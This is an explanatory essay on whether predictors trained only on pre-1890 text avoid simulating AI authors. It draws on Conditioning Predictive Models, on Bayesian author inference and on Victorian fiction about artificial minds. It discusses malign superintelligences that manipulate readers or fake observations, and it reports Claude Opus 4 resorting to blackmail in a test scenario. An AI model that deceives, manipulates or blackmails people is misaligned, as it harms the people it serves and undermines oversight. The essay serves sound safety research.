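# Do Ideas of Artificial Minds in Old Texts Undermine Predictors Trained to Know Nothing of AI?

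## Training predictors on old text to keep AI out

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first train it on an enormous collection of documents. In this phase, called pretraining, the program learns to predict what follows the opening of a news article, a forum thread or a piece of code. The *persona selection model*, a plain-language account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares the result to a very sophisticated autocomplete. A program that only predicts text in this way is a predictor. A later phase, post-training, turns the predictor into an assistant that answers requests.

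Some AI safety researchers hope to get useful work from powerful predictors without building machines that have their own aims. If a predictor could work out what a first-rate scientist would write after five years on a problem, it would produce much of the science. But a predictor trained on the modern internet has seen a lot of writing by and about AI systems, so it might predict what an AI would write instead of what the scientist would. One proposed safeguard is to train it only on text written before advanced AI existed. However, old texts already contain automata, golems and arguments that machines may one day rule. It is an open question whether these ideas weaken the safeguard.

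### Predictors, conditioning and the camera

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) set out to write the standard reference on using predictors safely. They explicitly assume that a large model is a predictive model of the world, meaning that it represents how the world works and derives from this which text is likely to appear. Nobody knows exactly what computation a large model performs, and the possibilities they list range from a loose collection of heuristics to a deceptive agent seeking power. They find their assumption plausible for the large models of the time, but are less sure that it holds after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

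A text predictor has to model the world because people write in response to their surroundings. To predict a columnist's piece about a strike, it helps to have some model of the strike as well as of the columnist. Hubinger and colleagues expect the predictor to model the writer's immediate circumstances in detail and remote events only roughly.

Suppose a predictor's training text ends in 1890, and a user wants it to write a treatise on electricity far better than any Victorian could write. The user gives it a title page, dated London, 1889, and a review in which an eminent physicist calls the book fifty years ahead of its time. Supplying text like this is called conditioning, because the predictor continues from a world in which the title page and the review really appeared. It infers which states of the world would most probably have produced these observations, then predicts the text those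 states would produce next, rather than following an instruction to be brilliant. Later observations can therefore change what it infers about earlier events. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of buried treasure: if someone digs it up in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably in the ground yesterday. The predictor's inferences also depend on what it has learned. A model with little information about Evan Hubinger might infer from his leaving the San Francisco Bay Area that he went home to his family, while a model that had learned he grew up there might infer an earthquake. The treatise the predictor writes will depend on who, or what, it infers the author to be.

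The comparison with a camera comes from an earlier report by Paul Christiano and co-authors, who imagined a predictor forecasting the picture from a camera in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief took the diamond and put a screen in front of the lens to keep the picture unchanged, a perfectly accurate predictor would forecast the same picture as if the diamond were still there. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a language model's camera is the data-collection process, which includes all the steps by which events become writing and developers gather, filter and split up that writing for training. The predictor has to model this process along with the world, because both determine what ends up in the data. In the 1890 case, the camera would include publishers, the librarians who chose which books to keep, and the software that turned scanned pages into text.

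A user can therefore condition the predictor only on things the camera could have recorded. The user can't condition it directly on the fact that a human wrote the treatise. The user can supply a title page with a man's name on it, but a hoaxer or a machine could also have put the name there.

### Why predict people

Hubinger and colleagues propose predicting the most useful things that humans would write, and avoiding predicting AI systems at all. They consider human writing fairly safe as a whole, even when it comes from rare and unlikely humans, but they don't have the same confidence in writing by AI systems. A powerful AI with hostile aims might write to manipulate its readers, and a predictor that treated such an AI as the author would output its best guess at the manipulative text. This could happen even if the predictor were neither hostile nor especially clever. They compare it to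 a human researcher who sincerely tries to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. His advice would be unsafe to follow even though he is human.

Researchers saw a mild version of the shift from human to machine author in 2023. Given the heading "The future of AI", OpenAI's text-davinci-002 wrote a bland article about jobs and misuse that ended by saying an AI writer had written it. When they asked for the author at the top of the article, the model answered "Sophia". They caution that OpenAI's fine-tuning may have made the model more likely to present itself as an AI, so this is more an illustration than a measurement.

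Their chess example is more convincing. An exceptionally strong game suggested exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a machine. The same will happen in other fields as AI improves. This is a problem because people would want outstanding work from a predictor, and asking for it would give the predictor evidence that no human wrote the work.

A user could condition the predictor on a world where AI has stalled, say because a disaster destroyed the chip factories. Hubinger and colleagues consider a nuclear war that leaves enough researchers alive to carry on. Such scenarios make it less likely that anyone builds a dangerous AI later. They do not reduce the chance that one already exists and could fake whatever the user conditions on, so the risk cannot fall below the probability the predictor gives that possibility.

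### Predicting the past

To lower the floor, Hubinger and colleagues propose training a model only on data from the past and having it predict only up to the present. A model trained on this year's text has to assign some probability to a superintelligence already existing, and they note that uncertainty about what other laboratories are doing could by itself make that probability quite high. A model trained only on past data would instead assign the probability that fit the evidence at the time. For the model whose text stops in 1890, this is roughly the probability a very well-read observer in 1890 would have given to a superhuman artificial mind already being at work in the world. That must be tiny, though a sound predictor would not put it at exactly zero.

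Hubinger and colleagues don't name a year for the historical cutoff, the date after which no text may enter the training data. They suggest that people might assemble large datasets from the material available in 2023 and keep using them long afterwards, so a cutoff in the 2020s would fit their reasoning. A nineteenth-century cutoff takes the same idea much further. Owain Evans's talk *Vintage Large Language Models* discusses models whose training text ends in 2019, 1900 or even AD 200. An old-text model, which Evans calls a vintage model, is one that developers train from scratch on text from before such a cutoff. Several exist, including talkie, whose training text ends with 1930, according to *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026). The filters used on that text still let some later facts through. Evans expects a little of this leakage in any old-text model, since even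 the choice of which old documents to preserve reflects later interests.

A second benefit is that a prediction about the past cannot change what it predicts, provided the predictor does not mistake the past for its own present. A forecast that a share price will fall, by contrast, may cause the fall if traders act on it by selling. Hubinger and colleagues see a weakness here too, because a model that can reason about itself might treat its own existence as information from after the cutoff.

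A predictor trained only on old text cannot answer any question that depends on later events, and its developers must give up most of the available data. Evans estimates that a modern model needs perhaps 50 trillion words, while Levine and colleagues trained talkie on 260 billion tokens, each a word or a piece of one.

Training on everything and then asking about a past that never happened would be far easier, but Hubinger and colleagues trust this approach less. Suppose a model has learned from text up to 2022, and a user conditions on a nuclear war in 2020, which contradicts the training data. The model might continue from an alternative 2020, as the user wants, but it might also infer that the scene is fiction or that deceptive superintelligences have tampered with the record, or it might drift back towards what actually happened. The treatise raises the same problem. A modern model's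 training data contain plenty of evidence that no such book appeared in 1889 and that AI systems write Victorian pastiche on request, so a machine author is an ordinary explanation for the title page, whereas it would be an exotic one for the 1890 model.

The authors would consider the cheaper approach very promising if a model generalised well to invented pasts, because users could then simulate long stretches of history without AI. They worry about relying on it before anyone understands how the model interprets the request. Labels and instructions do not obviously help. Evans describes a "compartmentalized" model, trained on dated documents from every period and then prompted for a particular year, but he does not count it as truly vintage because later knowledge may leak in. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) uses prompts telling a modern model that its memory ends on 31 December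 of some year and that it must assume it never learned anything later, but the later knowledge is still in the model.

An old cutoff makes AI authorship a less likely explanation for a work of genius, but it does not make the work itself any more likely. The 1890 model still assigns a very low probability to a masterpiece from 1889. Hubinger and colleagues warn that very unlikely observations can lead a predictor to infer that something strange is going on. They also limit what conditioning can safely deliver to about what a group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in, say, five years. A treatise somewhat beyond the best physicists of the day might fall within that limit, but a request for one beyond any conceivable human society would exceed it and more or less force the predictor to attribute the text to a nonhuman author.

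### What the old stories might do

A corpus that ends in 1900 predates electronic computers but contains ideas of artificial minds. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, a manufactured creature argues and kills, and Samuel Butler speculated that machines evolve and could come to dominate their makers. Both were in print well before 1890, so the predictor asked for the treatise has some material for constructing an artificial author.

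The knowledge claim holds that having the concept of an artificial agent is enough to make a predictor unsafe. Hubinger and colleagues make part of the case for this in their own paper. They argue that the training data need not contain an actual malign superintelligence, since a model only has to represent that one could exist and might do harm. A model could learn that much from Butler. Johannes Treutlein, one of their co-authors, adds in *training goals for large language models* that a model of human text must already represent scheming and deceit, so an extra deceptive agent or two might add very little complexity.

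Experiments also suggest that training on text about AI affects how models behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made misaligned behaviour notably more common, while extra documents about aligned AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Anthropic reached a similar view of its model Opus 4, which had resorted to blackmail in a test scenario. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company traced the behaviour mainly to internet text about evil, self-preserving AI. But Opus 4 was acting as an AI at the time, so the stories were about the kind of character it was playing. Tice and colleagues likewise set out to test whether models take descriptions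 of AI as a guide to their own conduct. Neither finding shows that stories about machines would corrupt a predictor's imitation of a Victorian physicist while it continues his treatise.

A cleaner test would compare two otherwise identical models trained on text up to 1890, one of them on a corpus with every mention of golems, automatons and thinking engines removed. Both would get the same request for the treatise, under a human byline. If the model trained on the full corpus produced more manipulative text while still attributing the book to a person, that would support the knowledge claim.

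The authorship claim holds that harm arises only later, when the predictor predicts an AI author or speaks as an artificial character that pursues its own goals. Hubinger and colleagues judge human writing to be fairly safe, even though old books are full of poisoners and tyrants. Butler's work on machines is human writing too. For the same reason, they suggest removing AI-written text from modern training data while keeping everything people have written about AI. They hope a model would then learn never to predict an AI's output, however much it knew about AI, but they doubt that anyone can yet control what lesson a model draws from such filtering. A corpus from before 1890 contains no AI-written text to remove, unless later text has leaked into it.

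The stories could still be harmful even if the authorship claim is true. Anthropic's researchers describe pretrained models as able to simulate many personas, including fictional characters, so a user who asks the 1890 model to continue a speech by Frankenstein's creature should expect threats. The claim would be supported if, across different prompts, a single model trained with the stories kept the treatise as benign as it would be without them when the predicted author was human, and produced dangerous text only when the author or the character speaking was artificial.

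The two claims are hardest to separate when the treatise is very good. A predictor with no notion of a thinking machine might attribute the book to a genius, a hoax or a revelation, and reading Butler adds a machine as another possible author. Someone who holds the authorship claim can accept this and still say that there is no problem until the predictor assigns substantial probability to a machine author.

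## How a predictor comes to attribute a text to an AI

The 1890 model has a title page and a glowing review, and it must continue with the opening of the treatise. Its continuation depends on who it infers the author is. A forgotten genius would explain the review, but so would a crank with influential friends, a hoaxer, a novelist describing an imaginary book, or a thinking machine. The predictor has to weigh these candidates using only the text and what it learned in training.

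*Conditioning Generative Models*, an early post on the subject, poses a similar puzzle with a modern prompt. A character called Alice says she is the world's best researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and then does well on a set of research tasks. She may be a genuinely helpful expert, a machine that plays along until it can turn everything into paperclips, or an overconfident human who got lucky. A user can make the lucky human less likely by adding proofs of 132 theorems to the prompt and crediting them to Alice. But a scheming machine could also have written those proofs, so evidence of talent doesn't help rule it out.

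### Weighing the candidates

The predictor needs a prior and a likelihood for each candidate author. The prior is the probability it assigns to that kind of author before processing the text. The likelihood is the probability that such an author, if one existed, would produce this text. Multiplying the two gives the joint probability that such an author exists and writes the text. Dividing this by the sum of the joint probabilities for all candidates gives the posterior, the probability of that kind of author given the text.

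For two candidates, Bayes' rule is simplest in the form of odds:

P(AI | text) / P(human | text) = [P(AI) / P(human)] × [P(text | AI) / P(text | human)]

The left side is the odds that an AI wrote the text, after the predictor has seen it. The right side is the odds before seeing the text, multiplied by how many times more likely an AI is than a person to produce it. If the starting odds are 1 to 1,000 and an AI is fifty times as likely as a person to produce the text, the new odds are 1 to 20, a probability of a little under 5%.

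The predictor then continues the text. A good predictor's forecast is a blend of what each candidate author would write next, weighted by the posteriors. If the posterior for a machine author is 5%, about one continuation in twenty will be the predictor's best guess at what a machine would have written. Each new word becomes part of the text that the predictor conditions on, so a long continuation tends to settle on one kind of author.

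Hubinger and colleagues call the step from text to author "back inference" and offer it as a way of thinking about predictors. Their argument does not require a model to carry out these multiplications internally, only that its output change roughly as it would if the model carried them out.

### Chess games and an "AI writer"

In the chess example from Hubinger and colleagues, the same strong game points to a human in 1990 and to a machine in 2022. To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that machines play one recorded game in a hundred in both years and that a human reaches the required strength once in a million games. If a 1990 program reaches it once in a billion games, the odds are about 100,000 to 1 that the player was human. If a 2022 program reaches it every other game, the odds are about 5,000 to 1 that the player was a machine.

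In both cases, the prior was the same and the concept of a chess machine was available. The answer changed because machines had become good at producing what the user asked for. In reality, the prior also changes. Hubinger and colleagues expect AI systems to write a growing share of the internet, which raises the prior probability that a machine wrote any given article.

Their GPT-3.5 sample, an article whose closing line credits an AI writer, is weaker evidence, and not only because of the fine-tuning. They took that line to imply that the model by then gave most of its probability to an AI author. Its prediction at the top of the page was different, perhaps because the bland prose it had generated by the end was evidence of a machine author, or because a byline at the foot of an article is typical of AI-written pages. They had set the model to choose the most probable next word every time,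 and they got the same result when they repeated the test that day. They got a different result when they tried again later, so the model had evidently changed in some way.

### How well models recognise authors

Better evidence has since come from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which gave 72 models a single document each time, with no web access, and asked who had written the prose and who had supplied the ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy on the two questions together rose from 27% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 59% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 91% for the best models of 2026. Accuracy closely tracked general capability. So a predictor strong enough to write the treatise would probably also be good at noticing signs that a machine had written it.

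The best models can often go further and name the person. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer behind 55% of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. Success depended on how much of the person's writing the model had probably seen. When Claude Opus 5.5 was given 91 stories by writers it did not know, it identified none of them. A predictor could have a very specific candidate for the treatise's author if a Victorian physicist had several volumes in its corpus, but it would have no such familiarity with an invented name on the title page.

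Desai and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether an old date, like the one on the 1889 title page, can fool a model. In 9.5% of its explanations for wholly human documents, Opus 5.5 cited a date as a sign that the text was older than language models. When it used the same argument about machine prose built on human ideas, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, three of the strongest models changed at most four verdicts on either question, no more than when the researchers reran the same prompt. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was more easily swayed and switched 29 of its verdicts about the ideas to AI.

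So a strong modern model seems to judge who wrote a text mostly from the writing, and dating a prompt 1889 is unlikely to make it rule out a machine author. This is a reason to prefer training data with a historical cutoff over giving a modern model a prompt with an old date, because the cutoff changes what the model learned about who could have written a book.

But these models were answering a direct question, and most had gone through post-training, whereas a predictor continuing a treatise is not answering a question and has had no post-training. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six open-weight models, before and after post-training, on German texts written by people and by AI systems. He used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal states. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not,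 and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. In pilot work, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 recognised at most 7% and 14%, respectively, of the chat messages they had written. Those messages were short, while the documents in the study by Desai and colleagues averaged 751 words, and the best models in that study were newer.

Laubrock also tested whether models follow something very close to Bayes' rule, by telling each model how common AI texts were and measuring how far this moved its answer. An ideal observer would shift its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by exactly the change in the stated prior log-odds. The base models, which had only been pretrained, shifted by less, and most post-trained models shifted by more. Telling a base model that machine authors are extremely rare may therefore move it less than it should. A historical cutoff doesn't rely on such a statement, though nobody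 has shown that base models make better use of the rates they learn in training.

Findings on whether models recognise their own writing are equally mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some earlier studies found the ability, while another found that models merely picked the answer they rated best. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), Ackerman and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B could recognise its own writing but the base version did poorly. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found a clear signal in models' internal activations, even for very short summaries. But one model, Ministral-3-8B-Instruct, mostly assigned human summaries a higher probability than its own, so the probability a model gives a text is a poor guide to who wrote it.

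Asking the 1890 model "who wrote this treatise?" would therefore be a weak safety check. A probe on its internal states would probably be better, if researchers could find enough examples of machine authors to train one. An old corpus contains none, so they would have to supply modern examples, and it is unclear how the model would represent them.

### The treatise in numbers

The same calculation applies to the treatise. Let h be the joint probability that a human author exists and produces the treatise, and let p be the same probability for an AI author. With no other candidates, the posterior probability of an AI author is p / (p + h). The values below are illustrative; nobody has measured them in any model.

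| Predictor and request | AI author, p | Human author, h | Hoax or fiction | Posterior for an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern model, excellent treatise | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | left out | about 0.999 |
| 1890 model, excellent treatise | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ | left out | about 10⁻⁶ |
| 1890 model, barely possible treatise | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | left out | 0.5 |
| 1890 model, barely possible treatise | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | about 10⁻⁴ |

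The first two rows show the purpose of the cutoff. Both models assign the human explanation a probability of one in a million. The modern model assigns a machine author a probability a thousand times higher than that, whereas the 1890 model makes it a million times lower and so writes as a physicist.

In the third row, the user asks for a book so far ahead of its time that a human author is as improbable as a thinking machine in 1889. Half of the predictor's continuations will therefore be written as if by the machine. This happens even though the cutoff still works in the ordinary sense of making a machine author extremely improbable, because every other author is now extremely improbable too.

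That row depends on leaving out the other explanations. Victorian readers knew about hoaxes, satires, forged documents and imaginary books, and old books contain many examples. If the chance of one of these is 10⁻⁸, it is ten thousand times the chance of an AI, and the posterior for an AI drops to about one in ten thousand. The model will almost always write what a hoaxer or a novelist would put under that title page, presumably an impressive-sounding but meaningless passage about the ether, so the user will get a useless answer far more often than a dangerous one.

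Hubinger and colleagues saw something like the useless answer in 2023, when they gave text-davinci-003, another version of GPT-3.5, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". It generated text saying that there was no single solution and describing what one might involve, as most people writing under that title would. When they relabelled the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model generated text that claimed to present a full solution and gave a general outline of one. The model had been fine-tuned, so this is weak evidence of how a pure predictor would behave, but it is the kind of failure that the last row describes.

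A frustrated user might try to rule out the hoax by adding observations. Hubinger and colleagues suggest showing the same post on several different days, detailed analyses by others, news reports, and signed testimonials. In 1889 these could be reviews from rival journals and letters from laboratories that had repeated the experiments. A sufficiently powerful machine could arrange all this, though a hoaxer would struggle to. If the extra evidence cut the hoax explanation from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹³ and left the other two unchanged, the posterior for an AI would climb back to about 0.48. The rival explanations kept the user safe by making the request fail, so removing them also removes that protection.

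It is not obvious which strange explanation a predictor would prefer. In the discussion under *Conditioning Generative Models*, one commenter worried that if researchers asked for a sufficiently odd world, the likeliest explanation would be that a deceptive AI had taken over years earlier and staged it. Another participant asked why this should be likelier than humans having done something odd. He argued that the model's prior comes from its training data, and that nothing makes it favour explanations with short descriptions. That reply is more convincing for an old-text model than for a modern one, because the old data contain many odd humans and no machines that had taken over.

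Hubinger and colleagues mention that the predictor might also infer that other, unspecified parts of the world were different. If physics in the treatise's world had advanced faster since 1850, the book would be less surprising, and h would fall less than it would based on the title page alone.

### Why no prompt gets below the floor

A user might instead lower the probability that the predictor assigns to AI authorship by conditioning on ruined chip factories or a nuclear war, but only to the floor that Hubinger and colleagues describe. A short formula shows why.

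Let q be the model's probability that a superintelligence able to fake the evidence already exists, and let x be the probability that the chosen observations would appear in a world without such a machine. The argument assumes that the machine can produce any observation it likes, so under that explanation their probability is roughly 1. The posterior probability that the machine is behind them is then:

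q / (q + (1 − q)x)

Since x cannot be greater than 1, this probability is never smaller than q. It equals q if the conditional was certain to occur anyway, and rises as the conditional becomes less likely. If q is one in a thousand, observations that had a 1% chance of occurring naturally raise the probability to about 9%, and observations with a one-in-a-thousand chance raise it to about one half. Conditioning on a nuclear war may prevent later AI systems from being built in the predicted world, but it also gives the predictor evidence that an AI is already controlling what it observes.

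The relevant q is the model's own estimate. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a predictor with an advanced model of international politics might consider nuclear war far less likely than its users do. A conditional that the users thought probable enough to be safe would then be dangerous.

The argument goes back to *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a 2022 post written under Hubinger's mentorship. The post expresses the problem as an update of 1 to x in favour of a manipulative AI. It explicitly assumes that the AI knows people run such predictions, wants to influence those predictions, and anticipates what people will condition on.

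A commenter on the post questioned the last assumption. If the machine has to guess which observations the users will pick, and guesses right with probability g, the update is g to x. When g is smaller than x, the evidence lowers the probability of a machine, possibly below q. Hubinger and colleagues accept that the floor drops if the machine is less able to match the observations. The commenter proposed choosing at random from many conditionals so that the machine could not predict which to fake.

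A reply showed why choosing the event at random may gain nothing. Suppose four events would each help equally, only one of them can happen, and each has a one-in-eight chance of happening naturally. If the user picks one at random, a machine guessing among the four has a one-in-four chance of matching it, so asking for that event doubles the odds that a machine is responsible. Asking for "any of the four", which has a natural chance of one half, also doubles the odds. Randomising was a roundabout way of asking for something less specific. The participants left open whether it might help in more complicated cases.

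The assumption of perfect faking is much harder to defend for the treatise. A machine would have to exist in 1889, understand electricity better than any living physicist, have some reason to write the book, and get it published in London under a man's name and with exactly this review. To aim the text at the people running the predictor, it would also have to foresee that someone would train a machine on old books and prompt it with this title page. Very little in the corpus supports any of this. So the floor for an old-text model is lower than the probability it assigns to a superhuman artificial mind existing, unless the model assumes that such a mind could and would fake anything.

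Moving the cutoff back also helps with a problem that Hubinger and colleagues find especially awkward. A predictor with accurate beliefs about AI is safe to use only in worlds where dangerous AI was already unlikely, so using it safely does nothing to reduce the overall risk. The safety of a model trained on old text doesn't depend on how likely dangerous AI is, because its q stays tiny even if somebody is building a superintelligence today. This holds only while the model predicts as if it were 1890, and evidence about its own situation could change that.

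### Asking for less

After training, the user can't do much about q but can choose x. The last remedy in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, "Ask for less", follows from this. Humans would have been more likely to fulfil a more modest request by themselves, so the predictor is less likely to attribute the text to an AI.

Under the strict form of this limit, users would never ask for anything beyond what a human would be likely to produce. Even under the looser limit of what a highly capable group could achieve, Hubinger and colleagues advise against asking for more than the model can deliver. If a model has the ability of a good physicist, prompting it for a treatise by a physicist of Newton's ability does not improve the treatise, but it does raise the probability of an inhuman author. They suggest drawing up a list of increasingly unlikely conditionals, measuring the quality of the output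 at each step, and stopping when it no longer improves.

For the treatise, the user could start with a review that calls it a sound textbook, then try "the best book of the year" and then "ten years ahead of its time". If the last two produced equally good physics, the user would have no reason to try "fifty years ahead". In the illustrative numbers, stopping there would keep h near 10⁻⁶, when it might otherwise have fallen to 10⁻¹².

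*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* adds that users should specify as little as they can. Each detail about how the treatise came to be written is another thing that has to be true, though it may make the treatise sound more plausible to a human reader. A user who needs only a good book on electricity shouldn't also specify that a country vicar wrote it in six weeks. The exception is a detail that makes the rest much more likely, such as a well-known physicist's name.

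Breaking a large request into smaller ones works only if the pieces stay separate. Hubinger and colleagues warn against feeding one answer into the next prompt. A year's worth of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so a chain of such prompts describes an increasingly unlikely world. Separate runs avoid this problem, but each could still produce a machine's text. If the chance is one in ten thousand per run, as in the last row of the table, a user should expect about one such text in ten thousand runs.

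That count treats the runs as independent. If the predictor assigns all its probability to one author of the treatise and only its users are unsure which, every run will come out the same way, and further runs add no risk. The 1890 model in the last row divides its probability among possible authors, so its runs would be independent.

### An AI author need not be malign

The calculation so far gives the probability that an AI wrote the text, but the danger also depends on what kind of AI it is. The probability of a malign AI author is the posterior for an AI author multiplied by the share of that posterior belonging to malign AIs. For example, a very strong modern chess game almost certainly comes from a chess program, which is harmless.

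One model can assign a lower probability to AI authorship than another and still assign a higher probability to a malign author. Suppose a modern model assigns a 99.9% probability to an AI having written the treatise, but a 99% probability to such an AI being an ordinary writing assistant. Its probability of a malign author is about 1%. Suppose the 1890 model assigns only a 50% probability to AI authorship, but a 90% probability to a thinking machine being hostile. Its probability of a malign author is 45%. These numbers are invented too, but they show that the model with less reason to suspect a machine could still be more dangerous once a user has asked for the impossible.

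Hubinger and colleagues consider using this deliberately. A user could condition on a world where laboratories build AI with great care, so that any AI author is probably benign. They doubt that this would work as the main safeguard, because the user would have to know which ways of building AI are safe. A prompt that announces a success can also backfire if the predictor gives the described method no chance of working, because it will then treat the announcement as a sign of error or manipulation.

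The text can also shift the malign share. A brilliant but subtly false treatise is more likely to come from a machine that wants to mislead readers than from one with no interest in them, which would have no reason to publish at all. The more a prompt looks like something only a manipulator would arrange, the more likely it is that any machine behind it is malign. An old-text model would also have to base its idea of how artificial minds behave on what people had written about them, including Frankenstein, in which the creature commits murder.

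### What the concept alone can do

The best support for the knowledge claim comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who argue that a predictor can predict a malign superintelligence from the idea alone, without examples. They expect models to do this even before a real one appears. If the idea is enough, a historical cutoff offers little protection, because a reader of Butler could have had the idea in 1872.

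But the passage describes only what a model needs to be capable of the failure, which isn't enough for the failure to occur. The argument also requires that a predictor give some probability above zero to a superintelligence having contributed to its training data, and that this probability rise when the user asks for something humans are unlikely to produce. Both should happen, but the probability can still remain tiny. If such a request raises a probability of 10⁻¹² a thousandfold, the result is only one in a billion.

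Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of exactly zero, however strange the text, so the concept of a machine author matters when a predictor would otherwise rule one out completely. A predictor that could not represent a machine author would attribute the treatise to a hoaxer, a genius or an angel. Once it has read Butler, it can consider a machine, and a sufficiently extreme request could make a machine the most probable author. The knowledge claim is right to that extent. A predictor that could not form the idea would be safer still, but one capable of writing advanced physics might put the idea together from clocks, calculating engines and the human brain without any help from fiction.

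A machine can be on the list of possible authors and still be far from the most likely one. In the 1890 model's first row, the machine's share is one in a million. To reach even 1% against the same human author, its joint probability would have to rise about ten-thousandfold, from 10⁻¹² to about 10⁻⁸. Old stories could cause that increase only if the predictor concluded from them that artificial minds might really be at work and publishing books in the 1880s, or that such minds were much more likely than it had estimated to write a book like this one. A story that every reader knows is fiction does very little to support either conclusion.

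## What writing before 1900 says about thinking machines

The hypothesis that a cunning machine wrote the 1889 treatise requires that such a machine existed, could write connected prose, had an aim, was willing to deceive its readers and knew more about electricity than any physicist of the time. Victorian readers could find each of these ideas in print, but hardly ever all in one work, and the works that came closest were novels.

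### Made beings in stories

Artificial men in old Jewish stories usually could not speak, let alone write. In the Talmud, a rabbi called Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no reply and tells him to return to dust. Later Jewish tradition called such a being a golem. In Jacob Grimm's 1808 version, a clay man understands commands but cannot speak. Some people told these stories as fact, but even someone who believed them would have had little reason to think a golem had written a book.

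In E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman" (1816), a student falls in love with Olimpia, an automaton whom a professor passes off as his daughter. She dances, sings and listens for hours while he reads her his poems, but she says almost nothing except "Ah, ah!" After people learn that she is a machine, some young men ask their sweethearts to sing a little out of time, to make sure they are not dolls. Olimpia has no aims of her own, and her makers do all the deceiving.

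The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) comes much closer to the feared author. He learns to speak and read by spying on a family, studies Milton and Plutarch, and frames a servant for a murder he committed by planting a stolen portrait on her. She is hanged. He also cuts taunts into trees and stones for his maker to find, and copies out letters to prove that his life story is true. The ship's captain who narrates the novel says that these letters and a glimpse of the creature convinced him more than Frankenstein's assurances.

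A predictor could learn from this that an artificial being might use documents to win people's trust. But it would also learn from reviews and later prefaces that a novelist had invented the creature.

In *Tomorrow's Eve* (1886), by Auguste Villiers de l'Isle-Adam, a fictional Thomas Edison builds an android called Hadaly to replace a lord's shallow mistress. The lord mistakes her for the real woman. But her conversation is the work of the best poets and thinkers of the age, which Edison commissioned and recorded on golden phonographs. The spirit of a woman in a trance also acts through her. An English-only corpus might hold little trace of the book, because no full English translation appeared until the 1980s.

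In Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master" (1899), a chess-playing automaton strangles its inventor after he checkmates it. The automaton has a temper and a goal, but it doesn't write, and the narrator is unsure at the end of what he saw. The story was published after the 1890 cutoff, so it would appear only in the training data of a model with a slightly later cutoff.

### Predictions that machines will rule

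Samuel Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he wrote *Darwin Among the Machines* for The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, in June 1863. The article applied Darwin's theory to machinery. Butler had already published a dialogue for and against the theory in the same paper, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machine evolution.

Butler argued that machines had developed from the lever much as animals had developed from simpler ancestors, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. He wrote that inventors kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and that this power would one day serve machines as intellect serves humans. "In the course of ages", people would become the inferior race. He expected the machines to rule without ambition, jealousy or greed, and to treat people kindly, as people treat horses and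 dogs, because machines would need humans to feed, repair and breed them. He nevertheless ended by calling for "war to the death" against every machine.

The machines in Butler's letter gain power because people spend more and more of their lives tending them. None of the machines writes or lies. The letter may also be missing from many old-text corpora. Butler signed it "Cellarius", and a corpus made up mainly of books might include it only in a later reprint such as his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914).

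Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) would be easier to find. In the chapter *The Book of the Machines*, the narrator translates a treatise that persuaded an imaginary people to destroy most of their machinery. Its writer argues that consciousness once arose on a lifeless, cooling planet, so nobody can rule out that it will arise in machines. He notes that one train's whistle can warn another train only if the driver hears it. He then imagines machines that hear for themselves and whose language has become "a speech as intricate as our own". He would not put much trust in the moral sense of any such machine.

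This is the nearest Butler comes to a machine author, and he places it in the future. The treatise's author considers existing machines mere prototypes and does not fear them, but he is alarmed by how fast machines are changing. Anyone who took this literally would have less reason to suspect a machine of writing a book dated 1889, but more reason if the user dated it 1989, since machines might have learned to speak by then. Users of an old-text model therefore have a reason to keep the dates in their prompts before the cutoff.

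George Eliot's "Shadows of the Coming Race" (1879) imagines humans being succeeded by machines without consciousness. Her narrator has seen a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the light ones, and has heard of another that draws correct conclusions. He wonders whether machines might learn to repair and reproduce themselves, and then replace humans by natural selection. They would even hold parliaments, silently and without feeling anything. His friend Trost objects that machines are extensions of the human body and stop when people do. Asked whose premises these are, the narrator answers, "Nobody really holds them", and compares them to walking on one's head for show. A predictor trained on Eliot's text would have in its data both the idea of a machine takeover and a statement that few people believed in it.

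### Doubts that machines could think

The idea of a thinking machine was already in circulation when Ada Lovelace wrote her *Notes by the Translator* (1843) about Charles Babbage's plan for a general-purpose calculator controlled by punched cards. *John Clark's Latin Verse Machine* (Sharples, 2023) reports that her mother had called Babbage's earlier calculator a "thinking machine" ten years before. Lovelace herself considered the idea remote. She wrote that, to her knowledge, nobody had seriously proposed an engine like Babbage's before, or a machine that could think or reason.

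Lovelace held that the new engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. But she thought it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between notes in a form it could work on. She also thought it would calculate more reliably than people. She cited a comparison of about 295 published coefficients describing the moon's motion, of which only 101 agreed exactly in sign and amount.

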